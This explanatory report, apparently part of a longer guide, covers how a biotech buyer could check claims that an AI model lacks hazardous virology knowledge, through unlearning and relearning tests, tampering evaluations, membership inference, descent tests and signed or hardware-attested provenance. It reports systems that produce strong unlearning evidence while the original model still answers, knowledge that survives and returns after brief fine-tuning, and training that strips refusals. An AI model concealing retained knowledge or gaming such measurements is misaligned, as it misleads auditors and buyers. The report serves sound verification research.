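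A seller may instead run a before-and-after comparison itself and send the buyer the result. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) examines evidence of this kind, measuring how much less probable the forgotten text had become. Three of eleven unlearning methods usually produced weak evidence, and further training aimed directly at the measurement made it strong. In the paper's full system, the original model still writes the answers, and a filter discards drafts that the measurement would flag. The evidence is then strong even though the company is still running a model that contains all the text it was meant to forget. The paper presents this system as a way for companies to honour deletion requests, but a buyer worried about virology should ask what produced the seller's figure and which model is answering.

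### What recovery speed can reveal

A model's virology score can rise after fine-tuning because the model learned new facts or because it regained access to old ones, so a relearning test has to distinguish between the two.

Kaleem separated them by fine-tuning each model on the birth cities of half the invented people it had forgotten, then asking about the other half. Learning that one invented person was born in Oslo doesn't reveal where another was born, so a rise in correct answers about the second half suggests that the cities were still in the model. As a control, he repeated the fine-tuning with people the model had never been taught about.

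He also trained simple probes to read the cities from the models' internal activity. The table gives his results for the larger of his two models as AUROC against a never-taught model, where 0.5 means the test does no better than chance. The range for relearning in the first row covers both of his models.

| Version | Probe of internal activity | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, with the facts still inside | 0.83–0.88 | 0.65–0.80 |
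| Unlearned with NPO | 0.57–0.62 | 0.58–0.61 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Both tests detect the suppressed facts, so both work to some extent, but their results for RMU conflict. After RMU, the probe finds no more than it would in a model that never saw the cities, yet fine-tuning brings the cities back even more easily than it does in some of the suppressed models. The difference for NPO is too small to rely on. Kaleem ran the relearning test against a single never-taught model, so he couldn't estimate how much the result varies by chance.

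This is also the best reason to be careful with Dingeto's results on RMU. A model's internal activity can look the same as that of a model without the knowledge, while its weights remain close to a state in which it had the knowledge. A buyer who relied on the probe alone would pass a model that could regain the facts after a little training.

### The need for a model that never had the knowledge

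If a model's virology score recovers after an hour of fine-tuning, the result is hard to interpret, because a model with strong general biology knowledge might learn virology for the first time about that quickly. To tell whether the recovery was suspiciously fast, the tester has to give the same fine-tuning to a similar model that never had the knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues more generally that unlearning should be judged by comparison with a retrained model instead of by outputs alone.

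Even the starting score has to be compared with such a reference. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained without any of the forget set still gave the right information in a considerable portion of its answers about fictional authors, apparently because training on similar authors made some answers guessable. Zero is therefore the wrong target for an unlearned model, and a higher score doesn't prove that any of the removed knowledge survived.

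Slow recovery can also be misleading. *UNO* (2025) ran relearning tests on image-generating models. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less than a model retrained without the forgotten digit, while on celebrity photographs every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained model. The retrained model should be the hardest to restore, so the digit result suggests that unlearning can make a model resist new learning in general, or at least for a while. A seller could therefore honestly report slow recovery without having removed the knowledge.

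A buyer will rarely have the comparison model. *Deep Ignorance* had one only because it trained its own small models. For a large commercial model, only the developer could afford to train a matching version, and few developers would do it to reassure one customer.

If the test succeeds, it also leaves the firm with a model that has the knowledge the firm was trying to avoid. The firm would need suitable biological text, secure storage and a plan for deleting the resulting model. It should also check that its licence permits this kind of fine-tuning, since a seller could plausibly forbid it on safety grounds.

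A measurement that predicts recovery without any fine-tuning would avoid much of this. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) proposes one, J-Access, which estimates how accessible the leftover knowledge is inside the model. Across 398 checkpoints and eight unlearning methods, its value before fine-tuning predicted how much knowledge would return. As the title suggests, such a measure is best kept out of training, because if a developer optimises a model to score well on it, the score may no longer predict recovery.

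### Predicting the worst case

The firm may also want to know what a clever user could get out of the model, but searching for prompts gives only a lower limit on that. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examine whether changing a model's weights or internal activity gives a better estimate. They compare this to engineering, where bridges and buildings must pass tests under heavier loads than anyone expects them to carry.

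Researchers used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology and saved the model at eight stages of each, producing 64 versions. They added one version that another team had published, then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways, five using prompts and six changing the model. The table shows WMDP biology scores for the original model and for the best version from each of four methods.

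| Version | Before any attempt | After the best prompt | After the best change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

When the tester uses only prompts, the circuit-breaking model's score rises by just 2 points, and a buyer could reasonably conclude that the biology knowledge was gone. But fine-tuning the model brings its score back to within 5 points of the original model's. The fine-tuning was so brief that it can hardly have taught the model that much biology from scratch, so most of the knowledge must have been there already.

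TAR, a method designed to resist this kind of tampering, was the only one whose score stayed low. But it also made the model less able to write fluent text, and the team rated it the worst overall of the eight methods.

Che and colleagues compared the better of two kinds of fine-tuning with the best prompt on each of the 65 versions. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge on 64 of them. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private method, which most of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. If fine-tuning recovers little, a prompt that nobody has thought of will probably recover little as well.

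The team also tried to predict the worst result that prompts would produce for each version. Predictions based only on the results of other prompts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual outcomes. Adding results from changes to the model raised the correlation modestly, to 0.83. A rate of 60 out of 65 is also not a guarantee. All the versions came from one base model, and versions saved at different stages of the same unlearning run are similar, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent cases would.

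This test needs only the finished weights, some safe proxy questions and a small amount of suitable text, so it is the most realistic relearning test for the biotech firm. If the score jumps after very little fine-tuning, that is strong evidence that the knowledge was suppressed, even without a never-taught model for comparison. A score that stays low is weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent, because someone with better data or more patience might still raise it.

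A customer who can use the model only through a paid interface can't run the test but can ask the seller for the result. Che and colleagues consider such tests useful even for models that nobody outside the company can modify, because the results also indicate what prompts might get the model to do.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing its two gpt-oss models, OpenAI ran a test of this kind on the larger one. Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget of a few million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch.

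OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. It then trained one version to do better at biology tasks using a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges. It compared these versions with three open-weight models of the time (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

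Testing only the delivered model can be misleading. The released gpt-oss scored zero on long written questions about making biological threats because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above OpenAI's baseline for human experts on those questions, though it still fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with help from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The modified model scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test. No model, including o3, could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

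OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the modified model did not reach "High" in either area. The company also found that, on most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The study is a serious attempt, and more than most sellers will offer. OpenAI had better training tools than almost any attacker. It did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer mistake. But the company was judging a product it wanted to release, and it kept the modified versions private, so outsiders can't test them. The comparison also covers only the models of August 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

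The design has two larger problems for a buyer who wants to verify that hazardous knowledge is absent. The team didn't try restoring the documents that OpenAI's filter had removed from the training data, and it acknowledges that doing so might have increased the model's abilities further. The study therefore doesn't measure how easily somebody could undo the filter. The biology version could also search the web, so its scores combine what was in the weights with what it looked up. That makes sense for estimating danger, since attackers can search the web too, but the scores are weak evidence of what the weights contain. The study is evidence that releasing gpt-oss added little risk at the time, but it doesn't support a claim that the model lacks hazardous biology knowledge.

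### What the buyer has to hold

The table lists what each test requires. The last column assumes the seller will do only what its contract or licence obliges it to do.

| Test | Versions of the model | Test material | Computing | Would an unfriendly seller help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dingeto's recognition test | Finished weights | Multiple-choice questions | One high-end chip | No help needed if the weights are public |
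| Dingeto's concealment detector | Finished weights and earlier checkpoint | Multiple-choice questions | One high-end chip | No |
| Goel and colleagues | Before and after unlearning | Forgotten and kept texts | Small, once the models are running | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Before and after, on a monitored system | Forgotten and kept examples | Seconds per check on a small model | No |
| Relearning with a reference | Finished weights and a never-taught model | Text on the missing subject | Modest, unless someone has to train the reference | Perhaps the weights, almost never the reference |
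| Che and colleagues | Finished weights | Proxy questions and a little biology text | Small | No help needed if the weights are public |
| OpenAI's worst-case study | Finished weights | Expert data and expert graders | Up to millions of dollars | Only by publishing its own study |

Every test in the table's rows depends on what the licence permits. A permissive licence like that of gpt-oss lets the firm examine and fine-tune the model. A negotiated licence might provide the weights but prohibit modification, which would allow the recognition test but not fine-tuning.

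The before-and-after tests don't apply to a model whose training data was filtered, because no earlier version with the knowledge ever existed. Neither Che and colleagues nor Dingeto tested a filtered model, but a model that really was filtered should do well on both of their tests, with recognition near the level for unknown questions and no sudden jump after brief fine-tuning. The firm can run both tests on a downloaded model without asking anyone for dangerous material.

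## Inferring the training data from a finished model

A seller that relies on data filtering claims that no documents containing dangerous virology went into training. The biotech firm can test the model for hazardous knowledge, but it may also want to check this claim. Training on a text usually makes a model slightly better at predicting it, and membership inference uses this improvement to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data.

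### Comparing a suspect text with unseen ones

Suppose a tester suspects that the model trained on a certain virology paper. The tester runs the paper through the model and records the probability the model gives to each token. A high average is only a weak hint, because some papers are easier to predict than others. Better tests therefore subtract the result from a reference model that never trained on the paper:

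score(x) = average log P_model(x) − average log P_reference(x)

Here x is the text, and both averages run over its tokens. The tester computes the same score for similar papers that the model can't have seen and picks a threshold that few of them exceed. If 1 percent of the unseen papers exceed it, the test has a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

Early results on large language models were poor. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on Pythia, a family of models with public training data and up to 12 billion weights. No test reached an AUROC above 0.6 (0.5 is chance) on any kind of text except computer code. On biomedical papers, probably the closest match to the firm's problem, the best result for the largest model was 0.56.

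Duan and colleagues give two main reasons why it is hard to tell whether a model was trained on a given text. Developers train on enormous collections and use most documents about once, so each document leaves little trace. Seen and unseen texts also overlap. On average, 41 percent of the seven-word sequences in the unseen biomedical papers also appeared somewhere in the training data. Some earlier work had reported much better results, but it compared old Wikipedia articles with new ones, so a test could succeed by detecting differences between the two periods.

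To check whether the tests were just too weak, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Each test used 128 reference models, some trained with a given text and some without, and compared the suspect model with both groups. For models of 10 million to 1 billion weights, trained in the usual way with one pass through the data, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. For many individual documents, the result was close to chance and could change with the random order of the training data. No buyer could train 128 copies of a commercial model, so a buyer's own test will probably do worse.

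Results are similar on newer and larger models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests on open models of 1 to 32 billion weights, and the best test averaged an AUROC of 0.68. Scores stopped improving beyond 13 billion weights. When the seen and unseen texts differed in other ways, the AUROC shifted by as much as 0.42, so a careless choice of comparison texts can affect the score more than whether the model was trained on them.

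### One document or a whole collection

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment so far. The researchers repeated the last pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer published its exact training data and order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The developer's original model served as a control because it was trained on the same data apart from the insertions.

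Even with this ideal reference, a test with a false-positive rate of 1 percent caught only 3.8 percent of the documents that the model had seen once. A refined score raised that to 8.8 percent. The test caught 79 percent of documents that appeared eight times in the training data, though that figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

Testing many documents together works far better, as *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) had already argued. The table shows how the results of Banaei and colleagues depend on the reference model. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed to detect training on a collection 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

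| Reference model | AUROC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 at best | Not given |
| Checkpoint from before the last stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same data and recipe, different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

The firm could never get the twin, and it could get a retrained model only if the developer had published its whole recipe and data. For some open-weight models, it might get an earlier checkpoint. The seller's later training is less of an obstacle, because 89 percent of the average effect remained after the developer's full recipe for turning the model into an assistant.

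The firm would also need matching papers that the model had definitely not seen. Banaei and colleagues found that the model also got better at predicting arXiv papers they had never inserted, apparently because it had trained on other arXiv papers. This gain was nearly twice the extra gain from inserting a paper. A model trained on a lot of harmless virology could therefore look as though it had trained on the dangerous papers too.

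### Why a positive result is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text can't provide convincing evidence about a commercial model, however good they become. To know a test's false-positive rate, the tester has to know how the model would have treated the text if the developer had left it out of the training data. The tester can't afford to retrain the model to find out, and usually doesn't know what else was in the training data.

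Comparing the text with other texts doesn't solve this. Papers published after the model's training differ in topic and style, and unpublished drafts differ from finished papers. Publishing a text also affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and that a developer then removed every excerpt of her books from its training data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than the names she didn't pick, because the web is full of reviews, news stories and fan pages about him. Someone testing the model could easily mistake this for evidence that it was trained on the books.

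They do accept a few kinds of proof. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, it almost certainly trained on that passage. A publisher can also watermark its text, or hide a random string in it before release. Suppose the publisher picks the string from N possibilities and later ranks all N by how likely the model finds them. If the model never trained on the string, the chance that it lands in the top k is at most

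k / N

so a place in the top 10 of 1,000 gives a false-positive rate of at most 1 percent. A virology journal could do this for future papers, but nobody can add a string to papers that developers have already copied.

### Why a negative result is weaker still

The firm wants to show that the documents were absent, and for that the tests are much worse. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a given paper was in the training data, and it somehow has the ideal reference model. A test that catches 3.8 percent of seen papers and wrongly flags 1 percent of unseen ones comes back negative. The chance that the paper was in the data falls to

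0.5 × 0.962 / (0.5 × 0.962 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.493

or about 49 percent. The firm has learned almost nothing.

A negative result for a whole collection is more informative. With 13 pairs, the same calculation lowers the firm's estimated probability of inclusion from 50 percent to about 17 percent. But the experiment behind that figure inserted every suspect document into the training data. A leaky filter might let through only two of thirteen papers, and the test would be much less likely to detect that. The firm would also have to know which papers to test and have copies of them, and the result wouldn't cover any others.

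Small changes in wording can also hide a document from these tests. When Duan and colleagues altered a tiny fraction of the words in texts the models had seen, the tests classified the texts as unseen with high confidence. Yet a lightly edited copy of a dangerous paper would teach a model much the same facts. The traces a document leaves also fade during training. In the OLMo experiment, documents inserted early kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end of the stage.

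Goel and colleagues note that researchers have treated a membership test's failure to detect the unlearned data as a sign that unlearning worked. A test that performs near chance will fail on almost any model, so its failure can't support that conclusion.

Even a perfect test would only show whether a document was in the training data. The Harry Potter example also applies here, since a model could learn the contents of a missing virology paper from reviews and later papers that describe it. A document's presence also doesn't show that the model can repeat it. Of the 1,000 texts that the test by Hayes and colleagues ranked as most likely to have been in the training data, 713 were. A tester would have needed about 230,000 attempts to extract the easiest of them with 90 percent confidence.

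### Tests of descent

So far we have assumed that the seller trained its model from scratch, but many sellers don't. A company might fine-tune another developer's open-weight model on carefully filtered biology and truthfully report that its own data contained no dangerous virology. Any dangerous virology the model had learned from the original developer's data would still be there. An honest model card would name the base model, but the buyer may want a way to check.

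*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether one model was built from another. The test relies on the order of the training data. Language models tend to retain more of the texts they trained on recently, so a finished model predicts late texts slightly better than early ones. Because developers normally shuffle their data at random, an unrelated model should not be better at predicting texts that came late in someone else's run.

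The tester takes a sample of the original model's training texts, each with its position t in the order, and computes

ρ( log P_suspect(text), t )

where ρ is the rank correlation between how probable the suspect model finds each text and how late the text came. If the suspect model is independent, the correlation should be zero apart from luck. Because the shuffle was random, the tester can calculate exactly how likely luck is to produce a given correlation. Membership inference lacks such a guarantee for ordinary texts.

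The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become detectable with enough text. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was at most 1 in 100 million. Three of the weakest results came from models whose fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. One OLMo model still gave a clear result after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, although the test then required 256 million tokens of queries.

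The test also exposed a mistake in the public documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a Pythia model that researchers often use to study how training works. The documentation describes a training set with duplicates removed, but the order of the data strongly suggests that the developers trained the model on the version with duplicates. This seems to have been accidental, which is a little worrying for a buyer who relies on a less open developer's model card.

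The tester doesn't need the suspect model's weights, and can even estimate the probabilities from its answers. But the tester does need the original model's training texts in order, which almost no commercial developer publishes. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of a harmless subset, such as Wikipedia pages. Until developers do, the firm can check for descent only from a handful of fully open models, and a negative result doesn't rule out any other ancestor. Comparing how two models answer isn't a reliable substitute, because independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

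The question matters in practice. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. A small seller of laboratory software could easily be one of those companies.

### Learning from another model's answers

A seller's model can also inherit knowledge from another model without copying its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The derived models that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested started from the original model's weights, so their results don't show whether the test would detect a student.

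Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale of these campaigns and the use of intermediaries to get around US companies' terms and regional restrictions.

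China rejected the accusations the next day. The Foreign Ministry called them unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Its spokesperson added that she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral and common practice that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li, also writing for the state newspaper Global Times, complain that the agencies offered no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

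The advisory names teacher and student models in some detail, but some of the pairings are odd. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, yet those two models came out months after R1's release in early 2025, so they could only have contributed to later versions. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) independently supports the broader claim. It describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which showed increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output in training.

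Both governments treat distillation as an ordinary way to build a model, so a buyer should expect that some of its model's knowledge came from another model's answers, regardless of who is right about permission.

It is much less clear how much hazardous knowledge a model gains through distillation. The skills that the NSA, CISA and FBI list include legal work, software engineering and mathematics, but these don't show how much virology a student model learns. Chen and Li report that the agencies also warned that distillation makes Chinese models better at carrying out cyberattacks. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House official Michael Kratsios argued that distilled abilities may not hold up over time because companies will get better at detecting and blocking distillation. But blocking future distillation wouldn't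 remove anything from a model already on sale.

If a teacher model refuses dangerous questions, a student model trained on its answers should learn less than the teacher did. But the teacher's ordinary answers about biology could still teach the student a good deal of closely related science, much as training on some arXiv papers made other arXiv papers easier to predict.

The seller can run its virology filter over a teacher model's answers and record what the filter removed, but it can't filter the data used to train a base model that somebody else has already built. The firm should therefore ask which model the seller started from, which models' outputs it trained on, and whether its filter covered those outputs.

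## Signed provenance records and attested hardware

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where a model or dataset came from and what was done to it. It can tie the seller's answers about its base model and filter to the file the biotech firm later downloads, which answers sent by email don't do. Attested hardware adds a signature from the processor, covering the program it ran.

### One model's journey to the buyer

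A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long for the common SHA-256 function. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single weight in a model file produces a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint.

A digital signature, made with a secret key, shows who vouches for that fingerprint. A large model comes as many files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so the developer lists each file and its hash in a manifest and signs the manifest once.

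NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes how the company signs models in NGC, its online catalogue. Once a model is trained and packaged, NVIDIA hashes its files, records the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest just before publication and puts the signature next to the model. A buyer downloads both, along with a certificate containing NVIDIA's public key. A free program checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. The check fails if anybody has altered the weights since NVIDIA signed them.

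A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since the key's holder signed them. It doesn't cover anything that happened before the signing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing at both points.

A signature also doesn't make a statement true. A seller could add "contains no dangerous virology" to its manifest, and the signature would be just as valid if the model did contain it. CoSAI describes three kinds of signed claim: that a file has a certain hash, that a model came from a certain process and inputs, and that a model has a certain property, such as a test score. The firm can check the hash on its own computer. For the other two, it learns only who made the claim. CoSAI is a little careless when it writes that buyers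 "can be assured" of a model's test performance if the attestation includes it.

### Compressed copies lose the signature

Many people who run models on their own computers download a copy that someone other than the developer has compressed. Its hash differs from the original's, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. Whoever compressed the model can sign the copy, but that shows only who made it, not whether they tampered with it.

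An outsider could verify a compressed copy of a model by repeating the compression and checking for an identical file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded collections of such copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, because each left out the exact build of the compression program, including its compiler settings.

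The problem is mostly poor record-keeping. In a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai supplied two details that the model cards had left out, and then reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. The biotech firm can avoid the problem by downloading the signed original and doing the compression itself.

### Where a claim about excluded data could go

NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) manifest format, from the Open Source Security Foundation. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the OMS software in April 2025, and NVIDIA has signed all its own NGC models since March 2025. OpenSSF has integrated the format into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

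OMS has an optional section for annotations, where a seller could describe its virology filter. But *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists support for that section as still to come, and describes adding training data sources to the format as future work. As of 2025, a buyer can use OMS to identify a file, but it is not much help in tracing the file's history.

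A bill of materials has room for more detail. It is an ingredients list, an idea that software companies borrowed from manufacturing. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, as two of the main software formats. Both now have fields for AI. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes an extended version of CycloneDX that includes the model's hash, its data sources and the preprocessing steps. The preprocessing entry is the natural place to record which filter was used and what share of documents it removed.

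A list of data sources is a poor way to show that something is absent. If the list doesn't mention virology, the seller may have filtered it out or may just not have listed it. The firm needs an explicit statement that a particular filter ran over particular data.

Developers can adapt C2PA, a standard for signed histories of photographs and videos, to datasets. A C2PA record links a file's hash to the file's origin and later changes, which for a dataset would include filtering.

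Few developers fill in even the simple fields. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool to build CycloneDX lists from the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The lists averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, but this overstates how much developers disclosed because the tool can always fill in basics such as a version number. The model-card part, which covers topics such as limitations and safety risks, was only 19.5 percent complete.

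About 39 percent of those lists named a dataset. Only 7.1 percent of all 1.9 million Hugging Face models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) declared their training datasets, though many of those models are hardly used. Naming a dataset is also much easier than documenting what a filter removed from it.

### Recording every step in Atlas

A signed statement about filtering would be more convincing if the training system had produced it automatically when the filtering took place. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype built at Intel that automatically produces signed records of data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment.

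At each step, a helper program hashes all the inputs and outputs, then signs a record of the step that includes the hash of the records for its inputs. This links the records into a chain, so changing an early record breaks the link to every later one. The records go into a log that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter old ones. With a complete chain, the firm could start from the hash of its downloaded model and work back to the filtered dataset, then to the filter.

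The team tried Atlas on fine-tuning BERT, an older and fairly small language model, and on fine-tuning models that rank search results. Atlas added less than 8 percent to training time in tests the team calls preliminary. Neither case involved pretraining, where a virology filter matters most.

The firm's seller probably has nothing like this. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which describes a tool for producing signed bills of materials during training, reports that mainstream training platforms generate no cryptographic evidence of which data a developer used. A seller can't create such evidence afterwards, because if it signs an account of last year's training today, the firm still has to trust the seller's word that the account is true.

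### How a processor vouches for a program

Some processors can run a program inside a protected area, often called an enclave or a trusted execution environment. The computer's owner and its operating system are not supposed to be able to read or change what happens there. Attestation then works as follows:

1. The processor loads the program into the protected area and hashes its code. This hash is called the measurement.
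2. The program runs and produces a result.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the result with a key that software can't extract from the chip.
4. The buyer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and compares the measurement with that of the program it expected.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applied this to model cards. An enclave takes in a dataset and the training settings, trains the model, and signs a statement linking the hashes of the trained model, its architecture, the dataset and the settings. Other enclaves attest to a model's accuracy on a test set, the make-up of a dataset (such as the share of women in it), or the fact that a particular model gave a particular answer.

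The six models they trained had between 12,290 and 14.7 million weights. Attestation added at most 0.32 percent to the training time. For the largest model, which took almost 11 hours to train, it added about 1.4 seconds. The team measured this against training that was already running inside an enclave on an ordinary processor, so the figure excludes the slowdown from using an enclave and from doing without the specialised chips (GPUs) that developers normally train on. The largest model is also hundreds of times smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*.

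### Attesting a test instead of the training

Testing a model takes far less computing than training it, so testing is better suited to an enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer sends its encrypted weights into the enclave and the auditor sends its encrypted questions, so neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score together with hashes of the model and the test.

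This would suit hazardous knowledge well, because an auditor could use sensitive questions like the 122 withheld from the public WMDP benchmark. The design also addresses the swapped models described earlier, because when a customer uses the model through an enclave, each answer includes proof that it came from the model that received the published score.

The team tested Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge, summarising and toxic language, with 500 prompts for each. The table compares running the model in the enclave with running it on an ordinary processor and on a GPU.

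| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU, based on the prices in the table. Schnabl and colleagues put the extra cost over a GPU at 21.7 times, but that figure is for the ordinary processor. The whole WMDP biology test would still cost only about 15 dollars and would run for a day and a half if each of its 1,273 questions took 200 tokens.

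The lower score comes mainly from compressing the model to fit the enclave's memory, so the tested model differs slightly from the original. In the design, an enclave compresses the model and attests which original the compressed copy came from. This step would also fill the gap that Liu and Tsai found.

Newer chips remove much of the slowdown. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have their own protected mode, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that it slows an 8-billion-weight Llama model by less than 7 percent and a 70-billion-weight one by almost nothing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that encrypt the links between several GPUs and attest the processor and GPUs together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) is therefore out of date in describing the protection as limited to one GPU at a time.

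Training a large model inside enclaves is harder because it can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) largely agrees for the most widely available processor enclaves. Both propose training on ordinary hardware and using an enclave to recompute randomly chosen parts. This approach is similar to the proofs of training that other researchers are developing.

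### Chips that log what they train

The records discussed so far cover training that a seller declares. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how a government could detect training that a developer had not declared. He proposed that the chips in data centres save a copy of the weights in their memory at random moments and store its hash where the owner can't alter it. The developer would have to keep a training transcript, which records the data, settings and checkpoints behind each run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the developer for a transcript that accounts for each hash.

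The inspectors don't need to visit every chip. If a share q of the chips holds evidence of a forbidden run, the chance that s randomly chosen chips all miss it is (1 − q)ˢ. To catch the run with probability p, they need roughly

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

If 1 percent of the chips hold evidence, inspecting 230 chips gives a 90 percent chance of finding some. Larger training runs use more chips, so they are easier to catch. Shavit estimated that at a company with 100,000 chips, catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end would take about 770 inspections a year, while catching a smaller run the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take 24,300.

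Shavit thinks such a system could enforce rules such as a ban on training with code for cyberattacks, so it is relevant to hazardous knowledge. But it can't detect small training runs. For example, restoring the biology missing from the *Deep Ignorance* models takes far less computing than any threshold he considers. The system also misses older chips that lack the necessary security features, and any chips that governments exempt.

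Nobody seems to have built this kind of logging into a commercial chip. The protected GPUs provide a partial basis for it, because they can attest which software they loaded. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that detailed checks on what a chip is computing aren't yet possible without looking at the customer's code or data. The logging would be a tool for governments, and a buyer would benefit only indirectly.

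### What the buyer still has to trust

Every attestation depends on the chip maker, whose certificate makes the chip's signature believable. Anyone who extracts a signing key can forge results. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on hardware from a maker it trusts. But a single broken enclave would then expose the secret questions or weights.

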